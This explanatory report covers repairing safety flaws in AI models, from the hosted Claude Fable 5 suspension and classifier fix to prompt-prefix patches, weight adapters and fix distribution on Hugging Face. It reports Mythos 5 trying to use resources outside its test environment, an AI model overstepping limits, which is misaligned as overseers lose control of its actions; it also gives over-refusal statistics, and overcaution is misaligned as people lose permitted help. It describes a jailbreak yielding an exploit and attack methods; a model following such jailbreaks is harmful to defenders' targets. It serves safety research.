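# Who can fix a safety flaw in an AI model that no single operator runs

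## How an operator fixes a hosted model, and what is missing without one

An AI language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model and change it. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. Most people who use Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT never handle the weights. They send a request over the internet, the company's servers do the inference, and an answer comes back. A model that users can reach only this way is a hosted model, and the person or organization that runs the inference is its operator. A safety flaw is a fault that lets a model or its software cause harm that its makers meant to prevent. An operator that learns of one can change the model, put a filter around it or switch it off without anyone else's cooperation.

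Other models have no single operator. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can run a copy. In some networks, strangers' machines jointly serve one model, and in others a market pays the machines' owners in digital tokens for serving it. It is harder to say who could repair a flaw in these models, and the hosted case is the natural comparison. In June 2026, one hosted model was released, taken down and repaired in about three weeks.

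### Claude Fable 5, June 9 to July 1, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Anthropic explained at launch that their safeguards differ. It gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for misuse and stop the main model from responding. Requests that touched on hacking, or on most of biology and chemistry, went instead to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. In the early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

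Within two days Anthropic was adjusting the safeguards, some of which had worked invisibly. In a notice that Willison (2026) reposted on June 11, the company called hiding them the wrong tradeoff and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week, with nothing for users to install.

Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The finding reached the US government. Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) mentions a phone call from Amazon's chief executive to the White House and says it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US export-control agency, would not confirm the call when a member of Congress asked about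 it in July. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the government based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

That decision came on June 12. Late that Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, noted that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By midnight they were off worldwide, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. The suspension also affected programs that customers had built on the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*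 advised the law firm's clients to check sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows for anything that called the models, since even a company with only American staff could lose service.

The government acted because of the flaw, but the order's legal basis was foreign access. On its face, it required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, regardless of what the models might answer. It is doubtful that the law reaches that far. A user of a hosted model never sees its weights, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of prompt and reply as a release of the technology. The two sides disagreed completely about how serious the flaw was.

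*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that it bypasses its safeguards, and he likened the result to making a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic considered the flaw minor. In its tests, weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated.

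Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and took Anthropic's side. Her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* goes further than Anthropic did, arguing that the reported behavior was ordinary defensive work and that nobody could meaningfully fix it without making the model worse at repairing software. Moussouris saw the report because Anthropic had asked for a review, so her view is not quite independent. Still, Anthropic's comparison with other models is concrete, and the government has published nothing comparable.

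Anthropic still built a fix. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. On June 26 the government let Mythos 5 return to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow as quickly as possible.

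An operator can withdraw a fix as easily as it adds one, which matters when the first attempt blocks too much. Luta Security, Moussouris's firm, called the models' return mostly good news in *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, but complained that the guardrails interfered with defensive work. Anthropic has since loosened them. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters with the next version, Fable 5.1. Part of the drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities is most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. In November, Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported a further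 55% cut in blocked requests in early tests of Fable 5.2.

### The five steps of a fix

A fix, or patch, is any change that removes or reduces a safety flaw. The Fable 5 episode had five steps, and a fix for any model has to complete all of them.

Someone has to report the flaw to a person who can act on it. This went badly in June, when the finding reached the government but Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. The two sides then argued over what the finding meant. Anthropic later opened a public program for researchers to submit jailbreaks, promised round-the-clock monitoring of the key channels, and began drafting a severity scale with other companies.

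Someone then has to make the fix, which for a classifier is a small training project. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one. Anthropic staff revised the written rules that separate permitted from blocked content and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier on it, and verified that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use material. The work took several weeks and reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The June cybersecurity classifier took less than three weeks.

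Distribution means getting the finished fix to the places where the model runs, and installation means putting it into use there. Fixing a hosted model takes little of either. Anthropic owns or rents the servers, or deals with a handful of large cloud companies that do, and the new classifier applies to every user as soon as Anthropic turns it on. Uptake, the share of running copies with the fix in place, rises from zero to nearly 100% without users having to decide anything.

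Checking means finding out whether the fix works and whether it is really in place. Anthropic measured the 99% itself, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the center's researchers found them extraordinarily strong. But the 99% applies to only one technique. Anthropic holds that probably no model can be made proof against every jailbreak, and the UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress toward a general one in a brief test before launch. Checking therefore has to continue after the fix, and an operator can do this because all the requests pass through its machines. At launch, Anthropic made 30-day storage of all traffic a condition of using Fable 5, partly to spot new attacks that spread over many requests. It later offered business customers a system that keeps the data on their own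 cloud storage.

### Four kinds of remedy

The five steps can deliver a change in any of several places. One is the serving software, the program that loads the weights and answers users' requests. Ollama and vLLM are widely used examples that anyone can download, while large companies often run their own. Faults in this layer are ordinary software faults, fixed with an ordinary patch. Anthropic made a change of roughly this sort with Fable 5.1. New accounts on its programming interface can no longer edit the model's side of an earlier conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning. People had used that opening to copy the model's abilities into other models. Although Anthropic had full control and could have applied the change to every account, it let existing accounts keep the old behavior for the time being to limit disruption.

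An operator can also change the model's weights. Developers routinely give models refusal training, which teaches them to decline certain requests, and a refusal update extends this to requests the model used to answer. Every copy of the new weights then includes the change. Changing the weights can also correct behavior unrelated to refusals. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to try to use resources outside its test environment when it faced an otherwise impossible task. But new weights make a new model, and customers may want to keep the old one for a while. Fable 5 remained available alongside Fable 5.1.

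An external filter is a separate system, like Fable 5's classifiers, that inspects requests or answers and blocks some of them. It is comparatively quick to retrain, and the operator can make it stricter or looser without changing the model's weights. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to catch some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it made that margin wider for Fable 5 than ever before. But a filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but the systems around them make one a public product and the other a restricted one. If those weights leaked, whoever held them could run the model without the classifiers, and only its refusal training would remain.

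The last remedy is a takedown, which removes the model, or access to it, instead of repairing it. On June 12 this took Anthropic a few hours. A takedown is crude because it stops harmless uses along with harmful ones, and in this case it also took the model away from people who were using it to defend software. But it can give people time to work on a repair, and it does not require anyone to understand the flaw. Besides the operator, an intermediary (a firm that users or machine owners depend on, such as a cloud provider or a payment company) may be able to cut off access.

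### Three arrangements without an operator

Moussouris also objected to the June order because the capability in the Amazon report exists in every capable model, including foreign and open-weight models that US export controls cannot reach. Anthropic's new classifier does not cover those models either, so someone else would have to carry out the five steps for them.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes them. People then run the model on their own or rented computers, so each person operates only their own copy. Many first train the model further, merge it with another model, or compress it, and the result is called a derivative. A common kind is the quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware. The original developer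 can publish corrected weights, but doing so does not change any of these copies.

In a peer-to-peer inference network, many independently owned machines answer requests to a model together. Each machine, or node, may hold only a slice of the weights, do its part of the calculation and pass the intermediate result to the next node. A user's answer can therefore depend on several owners. If a fix changes the weights, nodes working on the same request must hold matching versions, so one owner's update is of little use alone.

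A crypto-incentivized model market, or token market, pays node owners in tokens for serving models or supplying computing power. The payment rules are recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement. A "validator" in such a market can be a participant that checks the quality of other nodes' work or one that confirms transactions on the blockchain. The first kind matters more for safety fixes because its scores can decide who gets paid. Unlike volunteers, node owners in a token market have a financial reason to follow the rules, but the rules reward whatever the market measures, which may not include safety fixes.

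The table shows who, if anyone, is responsible for each step. A party counts as responsible if the step is recognizably its job and it can carry the step out for all running copies. For Fable 5, every row would list Anthropic, with some help from the government on checking.

| Step | Open weights run by their users | Peer-to-peer network | Token market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The developer, for the original model; often nobody for derivatives | Divided between the model's developer and the network's programmers | Divided in the same way |
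| Making | The developer can, but nobody must | Divided in the same way as reports | Divided in the same way as reports |
| Distribution | Nobody; a hub offers the new file and users have to fetch it | The network's programmers, for software | The network's programmers, for software |
| Installation | Nobody; each user decides | Nobody; each node owner decides | Nobody; each node owner decides, with pay as a possible inducement |
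| Checking | Nobody | Nobody | Work-checking validators, if the rules make the fix part of what they score |

In all three, nobody is responsible for installing a fix, and almost nobody is responsible for checking. The two gaps make each other worse. Without a view of the machines, nobody can tell how many copies still run the flawed version, so nobody knows whether a fix has failed or hasn't been installed. One technical way to check is attestation, in which a machine's hardware signs a statement of exactly which software the machine is running. This lets an outsider verify what is on a node, but the node's owner still decides what to install.

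## Making a fix for a model's weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can try to repair the model. For an open-weight model, that includes the original developer, every company that runs a copy, and anyone else with a suitable computer. Their options range from adding one sentence of instructions to retraining the whole model.

### From a new instruction to a new model

The easiest fix is to instruct the model to behave differently. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that the serving software places before the user's message. Anyone running the model can add a line to it telling the model to decline a certain kind of request. A developer can also put that line in the chat template, a short file that comes with the weights and that the software uses to combine instructions and messages into one text.

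Either change takes minutes, but its effect is limited. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tested safety instructions on models they had deliberately made too compliant. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, an instruction lowered the share of unsafe answers from 68% to 28% for Llama-3-8B, but only from 70% to 57% for Mistral-7B. It made no difference against common jailbreaks, and every attack succeeded.

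A filter requires more resources because it is usually a second model. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, was built from a language model with 7 billion parameters (weights) and labels text safe or unsafe under a written policy. *Opir* (2026) points out that changing the categories means rewriting that policy or retraining the filter. Some newer filters make the rewriting easier. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight filter that applies whatever policy its user supplies but has no default, so someone has to write the rules.

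Other filters are less adjustable. According to *OpenGuardrails* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a strict mode that treats all controversial content as unsafe and a loose mode that treats it all as safe, so a deployer cannot tighten one category alone. But the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a version that can intervene while the main model is still writing an answer, without retraining that model. On a small computer, any such filter competes with the main model for memory.

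The next option is to train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged. A common technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds small matrices throughout the model's layers, while a learned prefix adds numbers only at the input. Another option is to calculate a change to the weights directly, without training. This can take less computing than training an add-on, but it requires more knowledge of what happens inside the model.

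Full retraining is the most expensive way to make a fix. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained reasoning models of 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, which write out their working before they answer. They first trained each model on worked examples of refusals, then selected practice prompts that were moderately difficult for it, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards better responses. A second model scored each response on whether the reasoning assessed the request's safety, whether any of it was harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and whether a refusal offered something useful instead. Full retraining produces a complete new set of weights, which everyone who runs the model has to download.

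### Safety policy patching

Arif and colleagues designed their learned prefix for a developer that has released a flawed model and doesn't want to wait for the next version. Training the prefix requires only written answers from a safer model to imitate, so the safer model can be a commercial one available only through an interface.

A language model turns each token, or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The patch, P, is 50 extra vectors placed in front of those for the user's request, and they need not correspond to any words. In Llama-2-7B each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has about 200,000, or 0.003% of the model's parameters. Ideally, training would choose the P that minimizes

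E[ KL( π_safe(· | x) ‖ π(· | [P; x]) ) ]

Here π(· | x) is the probabilities the flawed model gives to each possible next token after the request x, and π_safe is the same for the safer model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are, and E averages this over many requests. The patch should therefore make the flawed model's next-token probabilities match the safer model's.

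Developers often can't see another model's probabilities, so Arif and colleagues approximate this in two stages. In the first, they collect the safer model's answers and adjust P to make them likely, by minimizing

L₁(P) = −Σ log π(yₜ | [P; x], y₍<t₎)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the safer model's answer and y₍<t₎ is everything before it. Only P changes. They start it from the vectors of an ordinary safety instruction, which works much better than random numbers. In the toxicity tests it raised the share of prompts with no toxic answer from 34% to 82%.

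The second stage, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of answers to the same request: a good one, y⁺, from the safer model and a bad one, y⁻, from the flawed model. It minimizes

L₂(P) = −E[ log σ(βr) ]

r = log[ π_P(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁺ | x) ] − log[ π_P(y⁻ | x) / π(y⁻ | x) ]

where π_P is the patched model. The value r rises when the patch makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and β, usually 0.1, sets how strongly the preference counts. Arif and colleagues discard pairs in which the two answers are about equally safe or the "good" one is itself unsafe. Both stages are necessary. The first alone left toxicity close to its original level, and the second alone damaged the model's fluency.

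The patch worked well on the flaws it was trained for. Before patching, Llama-2-7B produced at least one toxic answer in 25 tries for 99.2% of prompts chosen to draw out toxic language. Afterward, it did so for 12.5%. For Llama-3-8B, the share fell from 98.3% to 45.8%. On 320 HarmBench requests, three quantized models gave unsafe answers 68–70% of the time before patching and never afterward. LoRA reduced toxicity slightly more than the patch did (73% against 69%), but it needed about 200 times as many parameters and slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the patch.

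Training the patch took about 1.7 GPU-hours (hours of work for one AI chip) and 1,079 examples, and its file is 4.71 MB. The safer version of Llama-2-7B used as the reference took roughly 96 GPU-hours, and its file is 13 GB. This comparison slightly understates the work behind the patch, because the patch copies a solution that someone has already found. That solution can come from a different family of models, though. Llama-2 ended up less toxic when it learned from Aya-23 or Llama-3 than when it learned from its own detoxified version. But if a flaw is new and every available model has it, a patch has no existing solution to copy.

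Arif and colleagues also attacked their patched models in three ways. One method had another AI reword the request up to five times, another added disruptive strings of text, and a third used ready-made jailbreak templates. All three succeeded every time against the unpatched models and never against the patched ones. Five rewordings is a small number, however, and they leave open whether stronger attacks would succeed.

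More importantly, they did not measure how often the patched models refuse harmless requests. There is some reason to worry about this, because on the HarmBench prompts, the patched and reference versions of each of the three models have the same perplexity (a measure of how predictable a text is) to four decimal places. That would be consistent with models that give nearly every request the same stock refusal. They also did not test what happens when users leave the patch out, but the flaw would return because the underlying weights have not changed.

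Patches for different flaws also interfere with each other. When Arif and colleagues averaged a toxicity patch with a gender-bias patch, Llama-2-7B went back to giving toxic answers to 100% of the test prompts. Training one patch on both flaws in turn, with some of the toxicity examples mixed back in, worked better, but the toxic share still rose from 43% to 58%. After a third round of training, this time on harmful requests, it reached 85%. A developer that issued a small patch every month could undo its earlier fixes and would have to retest for every old flaw each time.

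### The Safety Direction Adapter

A model's developer trains its "instruct" version to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Many people download this version and train it further for coding or another specialty, which can weaken the refusals even when nobody intends it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) presents a method meant to restore refusals in these derivatives, using the instruct version as a reference. The method has three steps and requires no training.

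They first run the instruct model on harmful and harmless prompts and record its internal state just before it answers. In each layer, they average the states for the harmful prompts, subtract the average for the harmless ones and scale the difference to length 1. The resulting vector v points from "harmless" toward "harmful" as that layer represents them. On a model with 1–2 billion parameters, this takes one or two minutes on a single older GPU.

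They then calculate a change to certain weight matrices in the same layer, namely those that write results into the model's internal state. For each such matrix W, the change is

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

To see what this does, suppose the matrix receives an input h. It used to produce Wh, and now it produces

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + λ v (vᵀWh)

The term vᵀWh is the amount of the output that lies along v. The edit multiplies that amount by 1 + λ and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. Han and Takahashi set λ to 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the larger ones, which strengthens the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests by 20% or 40%.

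The last step is to add ΔW to the derivative's weights. The change fits in a small adapter file that a deployer can load or remove. The same file works for any derivative with the same architecture as the instruct model, so deployers could use it even on models whose makers never published how they trained them.

Han and Takahashi tested it on 24 models in four families, including the instruct versions, using 15 public benchmarks. The table gives the average scores of the other models in each family before and after the patch. Higher scores are better throughout, so a score of 30 for harmless requests means the models refused about 70% of them.

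| Models patched | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B family (8) | 50.9 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B family (4) | 64.7 → 68.2 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B family (4) | 66.0 → 67.2 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B family (4) | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

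Both safety scores improved in every family, but every family also answered fewer harmless requests. This drop was largest in the largest models, whose average across all four columns fell slightly. Three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B models also got worse overall, which the averages don't show.

Some of the damage comes from the choice of harmless prompts. Han and Takahashi had included many that sound alarming. When they replaced the whole set with everyday instructions, one derivative's 4.8-point loss on harmless requests became a 1.2-point gain. RESTA, an older method that adds a much larger correction to the weights, matched the adapter's overall gain on the Llama-3.2-1B family. It improved refusals of harmful requests less but slightly increased the number of harmless requests the models answered.

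All of these numbers are rough. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 items. With a single judge, the measured safety gain in the small models could become a loss. The prompts used to find v were different from the test prompts but came from the same benchmarks.

Han and Takahashi did not test optimized jailbreaks or attackers with access to the weights, and they do not claim that the adapter withstands either. Their evidence on attacks is therefore weaker than Arif and colleagues', but they did measure the side effects.

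### Why a refusal is harder to fix than a line of code

A model has no equivalent of the faulty line of code that a programmer can find and change, because the same weights take part in many behaviors at once. Researchers have traced parts of refusal to particular components in some models, and the adapter depends on this kind of regularity. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that this does not show that safety as a whole is a filter attached to an otherwise separate model.

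Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation of how a fix spreads to harmless requests. Suppose that training teaches a model to give the answer y, a refusal, to a harmful request x. For another request x′, the probability of the same answer changes roughly according to

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how similar the two requests are to the model, judged by how each would change its weights. "How to kill a python process" is a harmless question about stopping a program, but it looks a lot like a question about killing. Lu and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger ones came to refuse over 90% of harmful requests, but refusals of harmless look-alikes also passed 20%. The two rates rose together throughout training.

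The wording of the safety examples also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture that included just 256 safety examples. When these opened with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot", the model answered only 39% and 41% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones in two tests. When the examples dropped the phrase but kept the reasons for refusing, it answered 71% and 60%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% in one test and rose from 2% to 6% in the other. Better data therefore removes much of the problem, but the model trained on it still refused about a third of the harmless requests.

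Over-refusal is also severe in reasoning models. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), one kind of safety training raised a model's refusals of harmless requests from 1.6% to 41.2%, and another kind raised them to 36.4%.

A fix can also reduce a model's ability. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on short, direct refusals. Its average safety score rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but its accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 10.2%, which would make the model useless for the work people chose it for. The researchers then had the model rewrite the training answers in its own words before learning from them. This raised reasoning accuracy to 48.7%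 and kept the safety score at 96.3%.

Researchers call such a loss a safety tax. Sun and colleagues define it as

T = max(0, J_before − J_after)

where J is the model's average score on ordinary reasoning tasks. They try to avoid it by training on safety and reasoning together. At each step they calculate one adjustment to the weights for safety, g_s, and another for reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, which means that their product g_s · g_r is negative, they replace the safety adjustment with

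g_s − [ (g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² ] g_r

This subtracts the part of g_s that works against g_r and keeps the rest. Sun and colleagues report that it eliminates the loss of ability and keeps over-refusal low. The mathematical guarantee is approximate and applies only to the kinds of reasoning in the training data. Still, the loss looks more like a problem with the training method than an unavoidable effect of the fix.

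The tests developers usually run before releasing a fix can miss these side effects. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 cases in which open models had given dangerous help. For each request used in their tests, they built 29 variations: 19 harmful rewordings, five harmless requests with the same structure, and five that used the alarming words innocently. They then tried four forms of activation steering, a fix that alters the values passing through a model while it runs.

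With one of these methods, Llama-3.1-8B refused 81.5% of the harmful versions, up from 31.2%, but the share of harmless variations it answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. Its score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.07 points, so a developer who checked just the harmful versions and MMLU would have approved the fix. Other combinations of method and model failed differently. With a second method, Mistral-7B still answered 96% of the harmless variations, but its MMLU score fell by nearly 12 points.

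Even 30 prompts per flaw are only a sample, since people can phrase a request in endless ways or split it into parts. The safety-trained reasoning models that refused so many harmless requests also refused every harmful request stated openly in a long text, but they were less reliable when they had to piece the harmful aim together from scattered fragments. So a developer can show that a fix works on the cases it tried, but not that the flaw is gone.

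### Who can make the fix

Most of the fixes above came from people who had not developed the models. Arif and colleagues, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM, patched models from Meta, Google and Mistral. Han and Takahashi, at a Japanese research institute, patched derivatives that strangers had posted on Hugging Face. Neither team needed the developers' help, so a competent outsider can still repair an old model whose developer has lost interest or gone out of business. An outsider could do much less for a hosted model, because they would not have the weights to train or edit.

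The original developer still has some advantages. It knows what data and methods went into the model, so it can correct the original safety training, while outsiders have to work from the finished model. It can also build the fix into its next version, so that the fix isn't a separate file someone could leave out.

A company that deploys the model knows what its users ask, so it is the natural party to check whether a fix blocks legitimate work. Han and Takahashi recommend that deployers with high-stakes uses compare each model with and without the adapter before deciding whether to release it. They would accept an untested adapter only where the stakes are lower or as a stopgap until an audit.

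Users who hold the weights can also remove a model's refusals cheaply. Unless developers find training that survives such changes, a fix to the weights mainly helps people who want it. It protects them from a model causing harm by accident or at a customer's request, but does little against someone who runs their own copy to misuse it.

Publishing a fix can make misuse easier. Han and Takahashi warn that others could repurpose their adapters to weaken refusals, so they plan to release them in stages, after a misuse review. But deployers can't install an adapter while it is under review. The outsiders who build such fixes also have no channel of their own for reaching the people who run the affected copies.

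## How a fix reaches copies and modified versions of an open-weight model

The original developer can distribute a fix through its own page on a model hub. For example, Google can replace a file on its Gemma 4 page on Hugging Face, and everyone who downloads the model from that page afterward gets the new file. People who already have the model get the new file only if a program on their machine downloads it from the page. Many of them never used Google's page, because they downloaded a version that someone else had modified.

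### Which copies update by themselves

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a folder with a recorded history. Each change is a commit, which has a permanent identifier called a hash. The current files are on a branch named "main", and the publisher can mark a commit with a tag such as "v1.0". Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains that the download functions fetch the latest version of main by default. To get another version, a user must name a revision, which can be a branch, a tag, a proposed change or a full commit hash.

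A program that loads a model by name alone therefore gets the developer's changes only when it loads the model. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* explains that the download software keeps a cache on the user's disk, which records the latest known commit for each revision and has a separate folder for each commit. If main has changed the next time the program loads the model with an internet connection, the software downloads the new files. A server that loaded the weights before the change and hasn't restarted still has the old ones in memory. Several popular programs for running models, including Transformers, vLLM and llama.cpp, share this cache, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, so a version that one of them downloads is on the disk for the others too.

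Other users pin the model, meaning they set their software to load one fixed revision. They are often careful users, such as a company that has tested a model and doesn't want it to change without notice. The publisher can move a tag to another revision, so a commit hash is a stricter pin. It always refers to the same files, according to an answer in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*. Hugging Face's *Downloading files* also describes an option for working offline, which returns the cached file without downloading anything.

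| How the user holds the model | When a correction on the developer's page arrives |
|---|---|
| Loaded by name, no revision given | The next time the program loads the model while online |
| Saved to a local folder | When the user runs the download again, which fetches only changed files |
| Pinned to a tag or another branch | When the publisher moves the tag or updates that branch |
| Pinned to a commit hash | When the user changes the hash |
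| Offline, or set to use cached files only | When someone reconnects the machine, changes the setting or carries the file over |
| Pulled through Ollama | When the user pulls the model again |

Users who load the model by name, or pin it to a tag or branch that the publisher updates, don't have to do anything to get a correction except, usually, restart a program.

Version names don't help much in telling whether a copy includes a fix. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) gives the example of a "v2" model with ten later releases and no "v1" on the site. The weight files had changed in 48% of the minor version updates it examined, so a small increase in the version number can mean new weights or just a new description.

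### Copies that someone else made

A quantized copy usually has its own repository, with its own owner and history. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on compression, used quantized versions of seven models in its experiments, six of them made by third parties. *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark*, by localbench, compared 53 quantized files from four publishers, all for one size of Gemma 4. GGUF is a common format that packs the weights and the chat template into a single file. When Google commits a correction to its own repository, none of those 53 files change.

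If a fix changes the weights, each publisher of a quantized copy has to download the new weights, quantize them and upload the result. Replacing a chat template takes much less work. In 2024 a user asked one publisher to replace an outdated template, and CISCai, in *Update chat template*, offered a script that writes the new template into a file without requantizing the model. But someone still had to request the change, and users then had to download the file again or update their own copy.

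Fine-tunes, which people make by training the original model further, are harder to correct. Overwriting a fine-tune with the developer's corrected weights would erase the extra training. Its maker can repeat that training on the corrected model, if the data still exist, or add a separate fix such as Han and Takahashi's adapter. Even correcting the template may make a fine-tune work worse if it was trained with the faulty one. Unsloth, whose software many people use for fine-tuning, tells users to run the finished model with the same template they used in training.

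A merge combines several parents. According to *Model Merging* (2026), roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard come directly from merging. In the simplest kind, the maker averages the weights of models A and B:

M = aA + (1 − a)B

Suppose that A's developer corrects its model by adding a change F to the weights. The existing merge stays the same. If its maker rebuilds it from the corrected parent, the result is

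a(A + F) + (1 − a)B = M + aF

With a = 0.25, the merged model gets only a quarter of the correction. That may not remove a quarter of the flaw, so the maker would have to test the merged model as a new one.

These derivatives also have derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model, granite-3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were direct children (13 quantized copies and five fine-tunes), and the other 128 descended from two of those fine-tunes. If the maker of either fine-tune ignores a correction from IBM, that whole branch keeps the flaw unless someone further down gets the corrected model from IBM's page.

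A developer that wanted to warn the users of every model derived from its own could not list those models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name their parent and that over half have no model card, the page that documents a model. The second figure is uncertain, because Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% later the same year. A model's parent can sometimes be worked out from its weights. In a test where every model had been quantized, the method in *Witness Overlap* (2026) found the common ancestor of all three model families and put all 37 parent–child pairs in the right order. However, it does not identify which models went into a merge, and it needs the weights in a common, uncompressed layout.

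Many repositories are also rarely updated after the upload. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71% of the models it studied had fewer than five commits. Some of the models with the most commits had that many because scripts saved a new file at every training step.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) provides the best evidence of what happens after a warning. The researchers started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had publicly flagged, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. They found 3,757 of these models in the code of 5,040 public GitHub repositories. People had also built 419 derivatives from 136 of them. One of these 136 was a small model that classifies the sentiment of a text, with over 655,000 downloads. The scanner had flagged its file format, and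 four of its 24 fine-tunes had switched to a safer one.

Code on GitHub may be abandoned, and the most frequently mentioned model in the study was one that Hugging Face uses for tests. The scanner had not examined most of the 24 fine-tunes, so it is unclear how many were dangerous. But converting a file to a safer format is far easier than retraining a model, and only a sixth of the fine-tunes had been converted. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign in the code they analyzed in detail that developers checked where a model came from or cleaned the file before loading it.

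The developer of an open-weight model cannot force a fix onto derivatives, but some people who publish them watch the original page and copy its corrections, as several did with Gemma 4. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, overstate this limit when they argue that no feedback path leads from derivatives back to the original developer, who cannot monitor them, revoke them or send them a safety update.

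### The Gemma 4 chat template

In July 2026 Google corrected the chat templates of its Gemma 4 models. The fault mainly affected tool calling, in which a model uses other software to do something, such as save a file. It wasn't a safety flaw, but a safety instruction in the same template would have to reach users the same way.

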